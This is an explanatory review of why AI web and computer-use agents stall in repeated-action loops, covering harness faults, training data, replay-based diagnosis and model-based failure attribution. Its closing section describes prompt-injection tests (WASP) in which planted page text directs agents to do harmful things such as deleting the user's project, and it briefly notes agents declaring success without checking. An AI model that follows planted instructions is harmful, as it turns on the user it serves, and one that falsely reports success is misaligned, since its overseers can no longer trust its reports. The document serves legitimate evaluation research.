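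The experiment shows that adding unrelated history and changing the starting page together make agents fail more often, but it doesn't show that long histories cause loops. The mix of errors had no clear trend as the history grew, and o4-mini had the highest success rate but also the largest share of loops among its failures. Agents with unrelated history also began on the wrong website, and in 40 to 72% of runs, depending on the model, they never returned to the right one. Some of the added failures may come from this extra navigation. Researchers could separate the two effects by also starting agents with a short history on the wrong site.

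Many of the agents that never found the right site continued the most recent unrelated task. An agent that should have been finding a theme park map, for instance, might keep looking for restaurants. This supports the idea that long histories make agents lose track of the goal, but losing the goal doesn't always cause a loop, because an agent can pursue the wrong goal efficiently. In one case it did, when an agent got stuck trying to continue an unrelated task. That agent completed the right task after the software gave it a summary of the relevant history.

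The agents' prompt included instructions not to repeat the previous action and to use their earlier thoughts and screenshots to break out of loops. Most agents that got stuck still repeated the same action until the limit, although a few tried something else after several attempts. Gumaan likewise found that telling small models not to repeat a failed call didn't reduce repetition.

There is better evidence that losing the record of an action causes a model to repeat it. Chen and colleagues took 300 histories from Qwen3-8B's tool-use runs and made two versions of each, one with the most recent call and its result and one without. They asked the model for its next action eight times per version. It repeated the call in 3.3% of cases when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was missing. Since the two versions differed only in that record, removing it caused the increase.

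Gumaan, by contrast, found that a record of a failed call encourages repetition. The results differ mainly because of who chose the call. Chen and colleagues removed a call that Qwen3-8B had made itself, so the model often made the same choice when it returned to the same situation. Gumaan's models would rarely have made the faulty call without seeing it first. When Gumaan let the models complete whole tasks, deleting failed attempts from the history multiplied exact repeats by 2.6, in line with Chen and colleagues' result. A record of a failed call can therefore help a model avoid that call, while the record's wording makes the call easier to copy.

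Qwen3-8B looped even with its full history, so keeping the record isn't enough to prevent loops. When the software summarised older steps, a quarter of all runs repeated a call whose exact text was still in the context. Agents still looped in 52.0 to 62.7% of runs when the summaries listed every action they had tried, about the same as with ordinary summaries. Many of these loops must therefore have a cause other than missing information.

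The effect of summarising may extend to stronger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped 2.9 times as often when the software summarised its history. But the comparison included only summarised runs whose history had grown long enough to need shortening. Such runs also give an agent more chances to repeat itself, so summarising may account for only part of the difference.

### Too few examples of recovery

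Developers often train web agents on recordings of successful tasks. If the person or model in the recordings rarely makes a mistake, the agent sees few examples of what to do after one. It may learn which button to click on a working page without learning to look for another when the click has no effect. Wang and colleagues found that agents got stuck in a similar share of their failures before and after training on demonstrations. This only weakly supports the explanation, because a share of failures doesn't show how often agents got stuck across all tasks.

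Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by training the same model, Qwen3-8B, in different ways and then counting loops. All the runs used summarised histories.

| Training | Runs with a loop | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Imitating solved runs | 42.7% | 21.3% |
| Imitating only the action that ended a loop | 37.7% | 21.3% |
| Penalising repeated actions | 15.0% | 24.7% |
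| Preferring the action that ended a loop to the repeated one | 6.1% | 25.9% |

A model trained to imitate successful runs still looped in more than two fifths of its own runs, as the explanation would predict. But imitating recoveries alone worked only slightly better. Loops became much rarer when training also marked the repeated action as wrong. A penalty on repetition worked better than imitating recoveries, even though it didn't show the model what to do instead. A lack of negative examples may therefore matter more than a lack of recoveries.

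Training can reduce loops without reversing their cause, so these results don't prove that Qwen3-8B loops because of its original training data. The tasks also involved calling tools rather than operating websites. A stronger test would train two copies of a web agent on the same number of demonstrations, with recoveries in only one set, and compare how often the copies loop.

Ordinary text has a similar gap. Xu and colleagues found that only 0.02% of sentences in a collection of Wikipedia articles repeated the one before, so a model trained on such text gets almost no practice in continuing after a repetition. When the researchers trained the model on artificially repeated sentences and penalised it for continuing the pattern, it repeated itself much less.

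### Reasoning instead of acting

Some agents stall because they keep thinking about what might happen instead of trying something and observing the result. Cuadron and colleagues studied this in February 2025 by comparing 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports for which an agent has to find the faulty code, change it and test the result. Some were "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

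Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored each run for overthinking from 0 to 10 without being told whether the repair had worked. Runs scored low if the agent waited for feedback after each action and high if it relied on its own predictions. Claude checked for analysis paralysis (planning without acting), premature disengagement (which here includes declaring success without checking) and "rogue actions" (issuing several actions without waiting for the first result). Four experts also scored 20 of the runs, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's.

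The score deliberately excludes loops. The judge's instructions include an example of an agent that applies the same fix three times and gets the same error each time. They assign it a score of 0, with the comment "Stuck in a loop is good," because the agent waits for feedback after every attempt. The study therefore covers a different kind of stall, in which the agent hardly acts at all, and can't explain why agents repeat failed actions.

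Models with higher scores repaired fewer bugs. Each extra point went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 16 points lower among the others. Reasoning models had an average score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for the rest. (The study's introduction describes this as nearly three times as high, but it is about 1.6 times.)

These correlations have other possible causes. Smaller models tended to have higher overthinking scores, but they are also likely to repair fewer bugs for reasons unrelated to overthinking. Difficult bugs may lead an agent both to plan more and to fail. One comparison avoids differences between models by using only OpenAI's o1. The researchers ran it twice on each task at its low reasoning setting and kept the run with the lower score. This raised its success rate from 21.0% to 27.3%, so the score helps to predict which of two attempts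 will work. But this doesn't show that overthinking caused the failures, since a run in which the agent gives up early also gets a high score.

The amount of reasoning doesn't seem to be the problem. o1 reasoned more at its high setting than at its low one, but its average overthinking score was slightly lower (2.43 against 2.77) and it repaired more bugs (29.1% against 21.0%). The study reports that the score was 35% higher at the low setting, but these averages differ by only 14%.

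Changing how the model issued its actions had a larger effect. When o1 used its built-in format for calling tools instead of writing actions as text, its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. A model's measured tendency to overthink can therefore depend heavily on the software around it. The new format could also have prevented simple errors in how the model wrote its actions, so less overthinking may not be the reason for the additional repairs.

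## How does the surrounding software let a stall continue?

The harness controls what the model receives after each action and whether the run continues. Even a model that reasons well can stay stuck if the harness doesn't return the results of its actions or keeps prompting it for another step.

A stall can continue when the harness doesn't limit how long a command may run. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a study of how models perform in different harnesses, includes two runs in which Kimi K3 had to move a text box to the left and the image editor GIMP hung because of the same bug. The openJiuwen harness, which stops a command after 300 seconds, reported a timeout, and the model recovered and completed the task. The PI harness has no such limit, so the model received no response and the run failed. openJiuwen also prompted the model to re-check its work, so the timeout may not explain the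 whole difference. A model can partly make up for a missing limit by setting its own. GPT-6 set timeouts on 56 to 67% of its commands in PI.

### The MALVA study

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, searched for faults of this kind in 40 open-source applications in which a language model operates a graphical interface. Sixteen were agents for the web, 17 for desktops and seven for phones. They compiled the confirmed failures into a library called MALVA.

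The researchers started with about 2,000 issue reports, in which users and developers describe problems with a program. Automatic filters and a manual review left 208 candidates. For the half that developers had already closed, the researchers looked for evidence in the discussions and code changes. They derived 62 tasks from the open reports and ran each one 20 times, with a limit of three minutes per run. In total, they confirmed 99 defects.

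They then checked whether each of the 99 defects also occurred in the other 39 applications and counted every case they could reproduce. This brought the total to 335 failures, which they sorted into 11 patterns across four phases of an agent's cycle.

| Phase and share of failures | Pattern | Applications affected | Web agents affected (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing the page, 26.3% | Acting on or reporting something that doesn't exist | 33% | 4 |
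| | Tying a target to the wrong element or position | 38% | 5 |
| | Hiding page state from the model | 18% | 3 |
| Choosing the next step, 31.0% | Not checking for progress | 65% | 11 |
| | Treating a security checkpoint as an ordinary page | 5% | 2 |
| | Sending the model more than it can take in | 48% | 6 |
| Executing the action, 24.5% | Failing to handle the format of the model's output | 63% | 7 |
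| | Changing the meaning of an action | 25% | 6 |
| | Acting before the program is ready | 33% | 4 |
| Reporting the result, 18.2% | Reporting before the page has updated | 20% | 3 |
| | Losing track of closed or broken sessions | 58% | 8 |

The percentages measure how many applications contain a fault, not how often their runs stall. About 70% of the failures came from searching other applications for known defects, so one mistake made in ten applications counts ten times. Shao and colleagues also kept only failures they could trace to the harness, the software between the model and the interface. MALVA therefore can't show what proportion of all stalls the harness causes.

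Many of the faults give no obvious warning. In 119 of the 335 failures, the application did the wrong thing without stopping. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) similarly found that crashes made up only 5.5% of the symptoms in the toolkits developers use to build agents, compared with 51.4% in deep-learning toolkits. Without a crash to end the run, the agent can carry on after a fault.

### No check for progress

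A progress check compares the results of recent actions. If several attempts have changed nothing, the harness can stop the run or make the agent try something else. Shao and colleagues found this check missing or inadequate in 26 of the 40 applications. They report an average of 3.08 cases per affected application, or about 80 failures in total, which is nearly a quarter of the library.

The clearest example comes from computer_use_ootb, an agent for Windows and macOS. It had to choose an option from a dropdown menu called "Numbers Covered":

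1. The model asks to open the menu. The harness clicks on it, and the menu opens.
2. The harness takes a screenshot to show the model the result, which closes the menu.
3. The model receives an image of a closed menu and asks to open it again.
4. The harness clicks again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

The model's choice is reasonable at every step, given the screenshot it receives. A screenshot that left the menu open would have solved the problem. A progress check would have ended the loop, though without selecting the option.

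This differs from the dropdown that Han's agent clicked nine times. That menu did open, but its options were missing from the screenshot. In its sample software for browser agents, Google lists this fault as a known issue on some operating systems and recommends using a hosted browser service instead. Google also suggests a script that replaces the menu with one drawn inside the page, but warns that this doesn't always work. A model that sees only screenshots can't easily tell a menu that has closed from one that is open but invisible.

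Other applications in MALVA made simpler mistakes. Bytebot opened Firefox but didn't check whether it had loaded, and Windows-Use kept typing into a field that had stopped responding. Agents that read only a page's structure had a larger share of their failures in this phase than agents that used screenshots. Shao and colleagues attribute this to software that wrongly treats a new copy of the page's code as evidence of progress.

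Commercial products may have the same weakness. In *Browser_subagent getting stuck in a screenshot loop on static pages*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes an agent that kept taking identical screenshots of a page until it ran out of tokens or time. This is one person's account. The model presumably requested each screenshot, but the harness could have detected the repetition by comparing the image files.

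### Page state that the model never receives

SeeAct, a web agent, needed a table column called "topics". The column was beyond the right-hand edge of the visible area, in a table that scrolled sideways:

1. The harness gives the model the visible part of the table, without indicating that there are more columns to the right.
2. The model looks for an element that matches "topics" and finds none.
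3. It looks again, but the harness still provides only the visible columns, so it reaches the same conclusion.
4. After several attempts, the agent stops.

Scrolling up or down would not have revealed the column, so the agent stalled and gave up on a feasible task. A person would probably have noticed a scroll bar or a column cut off at the edge. The model might also have tried scrolling sideways, but its observation contained no cue to do so.

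The harness can also create an obstacle and hide it from the agent. UI-TARS-desktop keeps a small transparent status window on top of other programs. When a user asked it to send a WhatsApp message, the agent typed the text and clicked where the send button appeared. The operating system delivered the click to the status window instead, so the message wasn't sent. If the agent looked at the screen again, it would still see the button in the same place and have good reason to click there again.

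Some harnesses change a correct action before carrying it out. When the model asked autoMate to scroll by 200 pixels, the software scrolled by 500 and overshot the target. A model that tried to correct this by scrolling back would overshoot again. (Errors in locating a target, such as the scaling fault in Han's agent, can have the same effect.)

### Feedback that comes too early or not at all

A page needs time to respond to an action. One application in MALVA, cua, reported a key press as complete before the operating system had finished updating the screen, so the next observation showed the screen as it was before the key press. Given this observation, a model may treat the key press as having failed and repeat it.

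*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how fast agents operate computers, measured how much it hurts agents to take a screenshot too soon after an action. Harnesses typically take two to three seconds to carry out an action and return a screenshot, which happens to give the program time to respond. The researchers built a harness that took 2 to 28 milliseconds and tested it with GPT-6 Astra on 50 desktop tasks, repeating the set five times.

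The time spent executing actions and returning screenshots fell from 12.7 to 0.3 seconds per task, but the average task took longer, at 99.0 seconds instead of 89.5. The model's own processing and the waits it requested must therefore have grown by about 22 seconds. In one run, the model opened a "Save As" window, but the screenshot it received did not show the window. It requested a second screenshot 5.8 seconds later, which did.

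Early feedback slowed the agent here, but the model avoided a loop by looking again before it acted. A weaker model might have repeated the action. On a menu that toggles with each click, a second click would undo the first.

In other cases, nothing the agent does can work because the environment no longer exists. Surf runs its agent on a temporary virtual desktop. During a flight booking, Surf tried to extend the session after the desktop had shut down, and the agent could not recover. In related cases, the harness treated a black screen or an expired session as normal, and the agent kept taking screenshots, refreshing and clicking on a desktop that could not respond. A clear error from the harness would have shown that further clicks were pointless.

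### Security checkpoints and oversized input

In MALVA, the WebVoyager agent triggered a CAPTCHA (a test to prove that a visitor is human) while searching for "cakes". Its software didn't recognise the check or signal the agent to stop, so the agent kept taking useless actions until it reached its step limit. When Google blocked a search by LaVague, LaVague likewise treated the resulting page as one it could operate normally.

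Shao and colleagues found this fault in only these two applications, both of them web agents. The low number doesn't mean that agents rarely meet such checks, because an application can show the fault only if a website challenges it during a test or a user reports the problem. (These checks also complicate measurements of how often agents fail.)

Oversized input was much more common, affecting 19 applications. One web agent, browser-use-typescript, could add more than 530,000 tokens from a single page to the input of a model that accepted 128,000. Another application, autoMate, kept 20 high-resolution screenshots, for an estimated total of 255,503 tokens against a limit of 199,000. Neither application checked the input's size before calling the model.

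This fault mostly stops runs or wastes tokens, so it is less closely related to stalling than the other faults. But shortening the history to avoid it can make loops more common, as it did with Qwen3-8B.

### Searching code for missing checks

Shao and colleagues also wrote MALVAGuard, a program that looks for these faults in an application's code without running it. It finds each place where the code calls a model, reads a page or carries out an action. It then searches the surrounding function, and any helper functions in the same file, for the check that should accompany that operation. If it finds none, it issues a warning.

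The researchers tested MALVAGuard on 20 further applications in which they had confirmed 112 defects. It reported 150 defects, of which 86 were real. Its precision (the share of reports that were correct) was 57.3%, and its recall (the share of known defects it found) was 76.8%.

In the web agent Skyvern, MALVAGuard correctly flagged a function that reported an action as completed without checking the page again. It also flagged a 0.3-second pause after a key press as an inadequate check. This was a false alarm, because the pause was part of a recovery routine that returned control to the model if the retry failed.

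MALVAGuard found every known case of oversized input, where the missing size check belongs right next to the call to the model. It found a smaller share of the missing progress checks. A progress check compares results from several steps, and the code for those steps may be split among one file that takes the screenshots, another that carries out the clicks and a third that counts the retries. A program that examines one file at a time can't trace how they work together. It also can't determine whether an existing check works well.

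### Loops without a limit

A harness that doesn't check for progress can still stop a stalled agent by limiting its steps. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 Python projects built with eight common toolkits for agents without an effective limit. Their program, IAL-Scan, traces how the result of one model or tool call can lead to another, then checks whether a limit covers any cycle this creates.

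IAL-Scan identified 340 possible cases, and GPT-5.5 helped narrow these to 74. The researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, across 47 projects. One was in NVIDIA's virtual assistant. If the model returned an empty answer, the software added the message "Respond with a real output" and called the model again, with no limit on retries. Each retry made the history longer.

The 47 projects are only 0.7% of those scanned, whereas 65% of the applications in MALVA had inadequate progress checks. The main reason is that the two studies counted different things. In the sales-report example, the agent stalled at step 5 and had a limit of 30 steps. Hou and colleagues would not count this as an unbounded loop, because the run is certain to end. Shao and colleagues would count it as a missing progress check, because the harness didn't notice that the clicks were achieving nothing. If $B$ is the step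 limit and the stall begins at step $k$ and never ends, the number of wasted steps is

$$B - k + 1$$

This comes to 26 steps in the example. If the developer raised the limit to 100 to allow for longer tasks, the same stall would waste 96 steps.

Hou and colleagues exclude agents that merely fail to make progress, since a program can't reliably identify them from the code alone. IAL-Scan also missed seven unbounded loops that the researchers found by checking warnings from two other methods, and repeat runs of IAL-Scan found only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases. But these misses are far too few to explain a roughly 90-fold gap.

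The samples also differ, because Shao and colleagues chose applications that operate graphical interfaces and had enough documented problems to study, while Hou and colleagues scanned many kinds of agents. Some toolkits set a limit by default, which makes unbounded loops less likely, but in other cases developers have to add their own. According to OpenAI's documentation for computer-use agents, for instance, the developer's software is responsible for enforcing execution limits.

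### How much difference does the harness make?

Changing the harness often has a modest effect on how many tasks an agent completes. The benchmark *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) compared 12 models in the same harness and found a gap of 16.8 percentage points between the best and the worst. Changing the harness while keeping the model fixed moved scores by only 4.9 to 7.2 points. *Agents' Last Exam* concludes that the model matters more. However, a gap between best and worst tends to widen as more systems are compared, and these scores don't measure stalling. The benchmark's breakdown of failure types also leaves out runs that timed out or exhausted their resources, and many stalls end that way.

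The harness may affect wasted effort more than it affects success rates. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 programming tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of 40. They link this difference to turns in which the agent neither edited a file nor issued a new command. Each harness also had its own pattern of failures, which appeared with both models. These were programming agents, and a turn without an action can include useful planning, so the result only suggests that web agents would show the same effect.

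No single harness is best for every model. Zhang and colleagues found across 52,168 agent runs that the ranking of harnesses changed with the model and the task. Even for one model, the better harness can depend on the model's settings. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna in OpenAI's Codex harness and in a simpler one that called the model directly. With little reasoning, Luna scored 75.6% in Codex and 61.8% in the simpler harness. With a medium amount, it scored 67.6% in Codex and 75.6% in the simpler one.

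## How can one find out what caused a particular stall?

A log of ten identical clicks on an unchanged page fits several explanations. The agent may have mistaken one icon for another, or it may have found the right icon but be following a plan that can't work on this site. The button may not respond to clicks. Or the button may work, but the harness may be taking each screenshot before the page has updated. The agent's written reasoning doesn't always help identify the cause, because the agent could write that its click missed in all four cases.

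Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, show how little a loop reveals about its cause. They tested agents on 2,910 short tasks, each built around one web component such as a date picker or a slider. Of the failed runs, 55.8% ended in a repeated action. The share was roughly 48 to 67% for every kind of failure they distinguished, from losing an open menu to choosing the wrong control. Observing a loop therefore shifts the odds between any two of these causes by a factor of at most

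$$0.67 / 0.48 \approx 1.4$$

The figure is approximate because their program assigned causes partly by component type and didn't test them. But it supports their description of the loop as "a symptom rather than a root cause".

A real run described by Aghzal and colleagues is just as ambiguous. The agent had to find deals for Great Escape, a Six Flags amusement park, but failed three times to select "Great Escape Park" from a menu. Between attempts it clicked the menu, and the software reported those clicks as successful. The menu may have listed the park under a different name, or the options may not have loaded. The plan may also have caused the failure, since the human-written plan for this task started by going to the park's own page.

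### Tests that change one thing

An investigator can distinguish between such explanations by changing one thing at a time. The table starts with the easiest test, which requires only the browser's records.

| Test | One outcome | The other outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the page before and after the action | Something changed, so the click registered, though perhaps on the wrong control | Nothing changed, so the click missed, the control is dead, or the effect is invisible to the browser |
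| Replay the step with a fresh observation | The agent acts differently, so its old observation was stale or incomplete | It repeats the action, so a better observation isn't enough |
| Name the correct element | It proceeds, so it had trouble identifying the control | It stays stuck, so it can't hit the control, the control doesn't work, or this is the wrong step |
| Give it a correct plan | It proceeds, so it lacked either the right approach or a hint in the plan | It stays stuck, so the trouble lies at least partly in carrying the plan out |
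| Shorten or clear the history | It stops repeating, so something in the history sustained the loop | It still repeats, so the current page and the request are enough to produce the action |
| Have a person try the same page | The person succeeds, so the task is possible | The person fails, so the page may be broken or the task impossible |

### Replaying a step

Models choose their actions partly at random, so a replay needs a control. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used one in a simulated back office of an online shop. Their software restored a failed run to a chosen step, replaced one action and let the same agent continue. It then repeated this with the original action, and they credited the change only with the difference in success. When they restarted runs at random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance, the probability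 of at least one success in five would be

$$1 - 0.723^5 \approx 80\%$$

One successful replay is therefore weak evidence. *CausalFlow* (2026), a related method, counts a step as a cause of failure if at least one of several replacement actions leads to success. Without a control, it could misidentify a step as the cause when the agent merely got lucky on another try.

If correcting a step saves a run, that doesn't prove the trouble began at that step. In Canale and Soulis's example, an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, and correcting either step can save the run. They also excluded runs that used up the step budget, reasoning that a single action can't repair inefficiency, so their results leave out many stalls.

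Testing a fresh observation doesn't require finishing the run. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that keeps everything before one decision fixed, edits only what the model receives at that point, and compares the model's choices. If $c$ is the original input and $\tilde{c}$ the edited one, the effect of the edit on a loop is

$$P(\text{repeat} \mid c) - P(\text{repeat} \mid \tilde{c})$$

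The investigator can estimate this by sampling the model repeatedly, without touching the website. Continuing the run is harder on a live site, where some actions, such as cancelling an order, can't be undone. Canale and Soulis could continue runs because their simulated shop was fully repeatable. Before each change, their software reran the earlier actions and checked that every observation matched the original exactly.

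Comparing a stalled run with other runs can help rule out chance. *VISUALSKILL* (2026) reports four word-processing runs that failed on the same paragraph-style menu, and treats this as evidence that chance was not the only cause. But the agents failed in different ways, so they may have had different problems with the menu.

### Supplying the element or the plan

*WebSuite* (Li and Waldo, 2024), an early diagnostic benchmark for web agents, tested types of action both separately, in small tasks such as clicking a named link, and as part of longer shopping tasks. The site logged each action, so Li and Waldo could identify which type failed. An agent called SeeAct clicked links well in the small tasks but failed at all 13 links in the shopping tasks. The logs showed which action failed but not why, and Li and Waldo had to watch the agent to discover that it was clicking the box around each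 link instead of the link itself.

WebSuite reveals less about stalling because Li and Waldo limited some small tasks to as few as two logged actions. They added these limits after agents in early trials clicked a single element dozens of times.

*ComponentBench* extends this approach to 97 types of component and includes a test close to naming the element. GPT-5 mini completed 48.9% of tasks when it received a plain screenshot and had to supply coordinates. It completed 78.5% with numbered boxes drawn over the controls, and 83.1% with a screenshot and the accessibility tree. The boxes alone closed most of the gap, so this model's main difficulty was probably finding or hitting controls. But boxes also show which elements are clickable, so this comparison can't separate poor aim from poor recognition. Boxes can also lower performance. GPT-5.4 completed 83.8% of tasks with coordinates and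 77.0% with boxes.

Aghzal and colleagues ran the equivalent test for plans. They divided an agent's work into planning (breaking the task into subgoals), execution (turning each subgoal into clicks and keystrokes) and replanning (revising the plan after a failure). To isolate execution, they gave plans based on experts' annotations to GPT-5 nano, which completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. With the same plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%. These small models failed at most tasks even with good plans, and the researchers conclude that execution was the main bottleneck.

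In their replanning experiments, the agent wrote a new plan after a failed attempt, using what it had found on the site. The share of expert steps that its plans matched exactly fell from 60.6% to 56.1%, or from 67.7% to 59.0% when it wrote them in a formal planning language, yet it completed more tasks. A plan written after exploring can fit the site better than one that only looks correct, so an investigator should try a plan on the site before using it as a test.

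The checking software could also have caused some repetition, because wrongly marking a subgoal incomplete would make the agent redo finished work. A model judged whether each subgoal was complete, and its judgments matched the researchers' in 41 of 50 cases. At that rate, if the errors were independent, all three checks in a typical three-part plan would be right only about 55% of the time ($0.82^3$).

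Bad plans cause some loops. *Prune4Web* (2025) describes an agent that had to open the list of most popular TV shows on Rotten Tomatoes, a review site. The agent spent 25 steps switching between category filters. The paper attributes the loop to planning, since its method was good at locating elements. Naming the element the agent intended to click would not have helped.

Giving the agent more steps is a quick way to check whether it was just slow. *Can Browser Agents Detect Accessibility Issues?* (2026) reports that raising GPT-5.5's limit from 25 to 50 steps did not consistently improve results, and neither did adding reference text about accessibility rules. More information about the page and how it responded did help, so the agent's main problem on those tasks was finding the relevant evidence on the page.

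### Editing the history and asking a person

Clearing the whole history is a crude test, because a record of a failed action can either encourage or prevent a repeat. A more informative test removes the agent's reasoning and keeps a plain list of its actions and their results. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) makes an even narrower edit in ordinary conversations, changing one of the model's earlier replies and then replaying the user's later messages.

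For *ComponentBench*, a person completed every task twice, which exposed broken pages before any agent was tested on them. The tasks took people 2.7 steps on average. Resizing a table column took them at most two steps, yet agents managed it in only 24.4% of attempts. But a person's success doesn't prove that the agent received enough information, because people watch the page continuously while an agent gets still images. A stricter test would give the person only the agent's screenshots and list of possible actions.

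### A constructed case

A hypothetical agent that works from screenshots has to remove a guest from a hotel booking. It clicks the bin icon beside the guest's name ten times, until its budget runs out. Every screenshot shows the same page.

The investigator uses a copy of the site to restore the run to the moment after the ninth click. In each replay test, the agent chooses its next action 20 times from that point. With nothing changed, it clicks the bin again 17 times.

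| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare the page before and after a click | A confirmation window opens after 0.8 seconds, but the harness took its screenshot after 0.2 seconds |
| Use a screenshot taken after two seconds | The agent clicks the bin again in 1 of 20 replays |
| Give it the position of the bin | 17 of 20 |
| Give it the plan "click the bin, then confirm" | 8 of 20; otherwise it usually waits |
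| Remove the first eight clicks from the history | 16 of 20 |
| Have a person try the page | The person removes the guest in two clicks |

The browser's records show that the button works. Each odd-numbered click opened the confirmation window, and each even-numbered click landed outside the window and closed it. The page therefore looked untouched after the tenth click, and an investigator who looked only at that point might have concluded that the button was broken.

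Giving the agent the bin's position made no difference, because it already had the right icon. Its approach had also been correct, but giving it a plan still halved the repeats, because the word "confirm" gave it a reason to wait for a window. Someone who ran only that test would probably have blamed planning. Taking the screenshot later almost eliminated the repeats without any hint, so the best-supported explanation is that the harness captured the page too early.

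### Causes that depend on each other

The harness in the hotel case also had no progress check. Suppose the investigator adds one that, after three identical clicks, waits two seconds and takes a new screenshot. The third click opens the window, so the new screenshot shows it. The investigator then runs the whole task 20 times under each combination and counts the stalls.

| Screenshot taken | Without a progress check | With a progress check |
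|---|---|---|
| After 0.2 seconds | 17 of 20 (85%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| After 2 seconds | 1 of 20 (5%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |

Fixing the screenshot lowers the stall rate by 80 percentage points, and adding the check lowers it by 70. Doing both lowers it by only 80, so the two repairs mostly prevent the same stalls and their effects can't be treated as separate contributions.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, divides responsibility between interacting steps using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Applied to these two faults, it averages the effect of introducing each one before and after the other:

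$$\text{early screenshot} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(15 - 5) + (85 - 5)\big] = 45$$

$$\text{missing check} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(5 - 5) + (85 - 15)\big] = 35$$

The two shares add up to 80 points. Shah tested the method on artificial models with known causes, where it correctly split the responsibility almost equally between two interacting steps. For someone repairing the harness, the table of stall rates is more useful than the shares, because it shows that either repair alone would nearly fix the problem.

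A grounding error can interact with a missing check in the same way. A click that lands beside a button wastes one step if the harness detects that nothing happened and the agent then corrects its aim. Without that check, the agent may keep clicking the same spot until the run ends. Researchers could reasonably classify this loop as either a grounding failure or a harness failure.

### Can a model diagnose a stall from the log?

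Running these tests on hundreds of stalls takes a lot of work, so researchers often ask a model to read the logs. Bi and colleagues tried to make this more reliable with a method called AgentScope. It first converts the log into a graph of each step's purpose, action and result. A model then answers narrow questions about possible failures, such as whether an action matched its stated purpose. Finally, it selects the failure that best explains the outcome.

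AgentScope identified the exact faulty step in 28 to 35% of the 303 runs with inserted failures. Models that read the whole log at once identified it in at most 4%. Even when AgentScope is right, its answer may not explain a stall, because the label "step loop" does not specify the cause.

Judges and annotators can also disagree about which step to blame. Bi and colleagues describe a web-browsing run that annotators labelled as failing at step 4, where the agent returned a page of search results without extracting the information it needed. The agent could still have recovered, but by steps 11 and 15 it was clicking the same page repeatedly. The annotators marked the first mistake, while Bi and colleagues consider the loop more decisive. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs its judge to blame the step at which a repeated strategy began. A judge can therefore score badly just because it follows a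 different convention from the annotators.

A high score can also mislead. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always blaming the last step was right 88% of the time on one set of airline tasks and 96% on one set of retail tasks. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found a similar shortcut in text-game runs that each contained an inserted error. General-purpose models located the error in 56 to 59% of these runs, while small models trained on the dataset's labels scored nearly 100%. But the agent's written reasoning stopped after the error in almost every run, and the trained models had learned to rely on this. When Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points.

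Canale and Soulis avoided labels by testing whether each model's proposed repair worked. Repairs from the 13 models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, raised the agent's success rate by 32 to 51 points over the control. Individual diagnoses were less stable, and GPT-6 Luna chose the same step only 74% of the time when given the same runs twice. A model's diagnosis can therefore help researchers choose which test to run first, but they still need to run it.

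## When does a stall hide or imitate another kind of failure?

Investigators can run such tests only on stalls they know about, and many evaluations never record stalls. A security test, for example, may record only whether the attack succeeded. An agent stuck in the wrong menu then gets the same score as one that recognised the attack and ignored it.

### Attacks that the agent is unable to finish

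Researchers often test web agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text on a page to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of runs in which the attacker achieves their goal.

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured partial and complete attack success separately. The tests ran on private copies of GitLab and Reddit, where the attacker could post like any other user but couldn't change the site itself. The user asked for something easy, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue, while the attacker planted text telling the agent to do something harmful, such as deleting the user's project. An attack was partly successful if a language model that read the agent's log judged that the agent had left the user's task. It was completely successful if the site's final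 state matched the attacker's goal. Each agent faced 84 tests, and the table shows four of the 13 set-ups.

| Agent | Partial success | Complete success | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, reading the accessibility tree | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using screenshots | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the accessibility tree | 53.6% | 0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o, reading the accessibility tree, with a warning in its prompt | 16.7% | 0% | 86.9% |

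The last two agents are equally secure if only complete attacks are counted. But the planted text diverted GPT-4o-mini in more than half of its runs, and the agent completed the user's task in fewer than a third. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence".

They also labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand for one user task and 21 attacker goals. In nearly half of these runs, the agent's first action after reading the planted text helped the attacker. Sometimes it later went back to the user's task, but often it became confused and clicked on irrelevant things, even while its reasoning described the attacker's goal. Most of the goals took several steps, so an agent that couldn't find the right settings page would fail at them as it would at any other task.

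Stalling doesn't explain the whole gap between partial and complete attack success. For o1, at least 69.0% of runs were diverted without the attack succeeding, but only 29.8% of runs failed the user's task. So in at least 39.2% of its runs, o1 left the user's task, failed to complete the attack and still did what the user had asked. GPT-4o-mini failed the user's task so often that all of its diverted runs could have ended in a stall. *WASP* doesn't count stalls, so the actual number of stalls is unknown.

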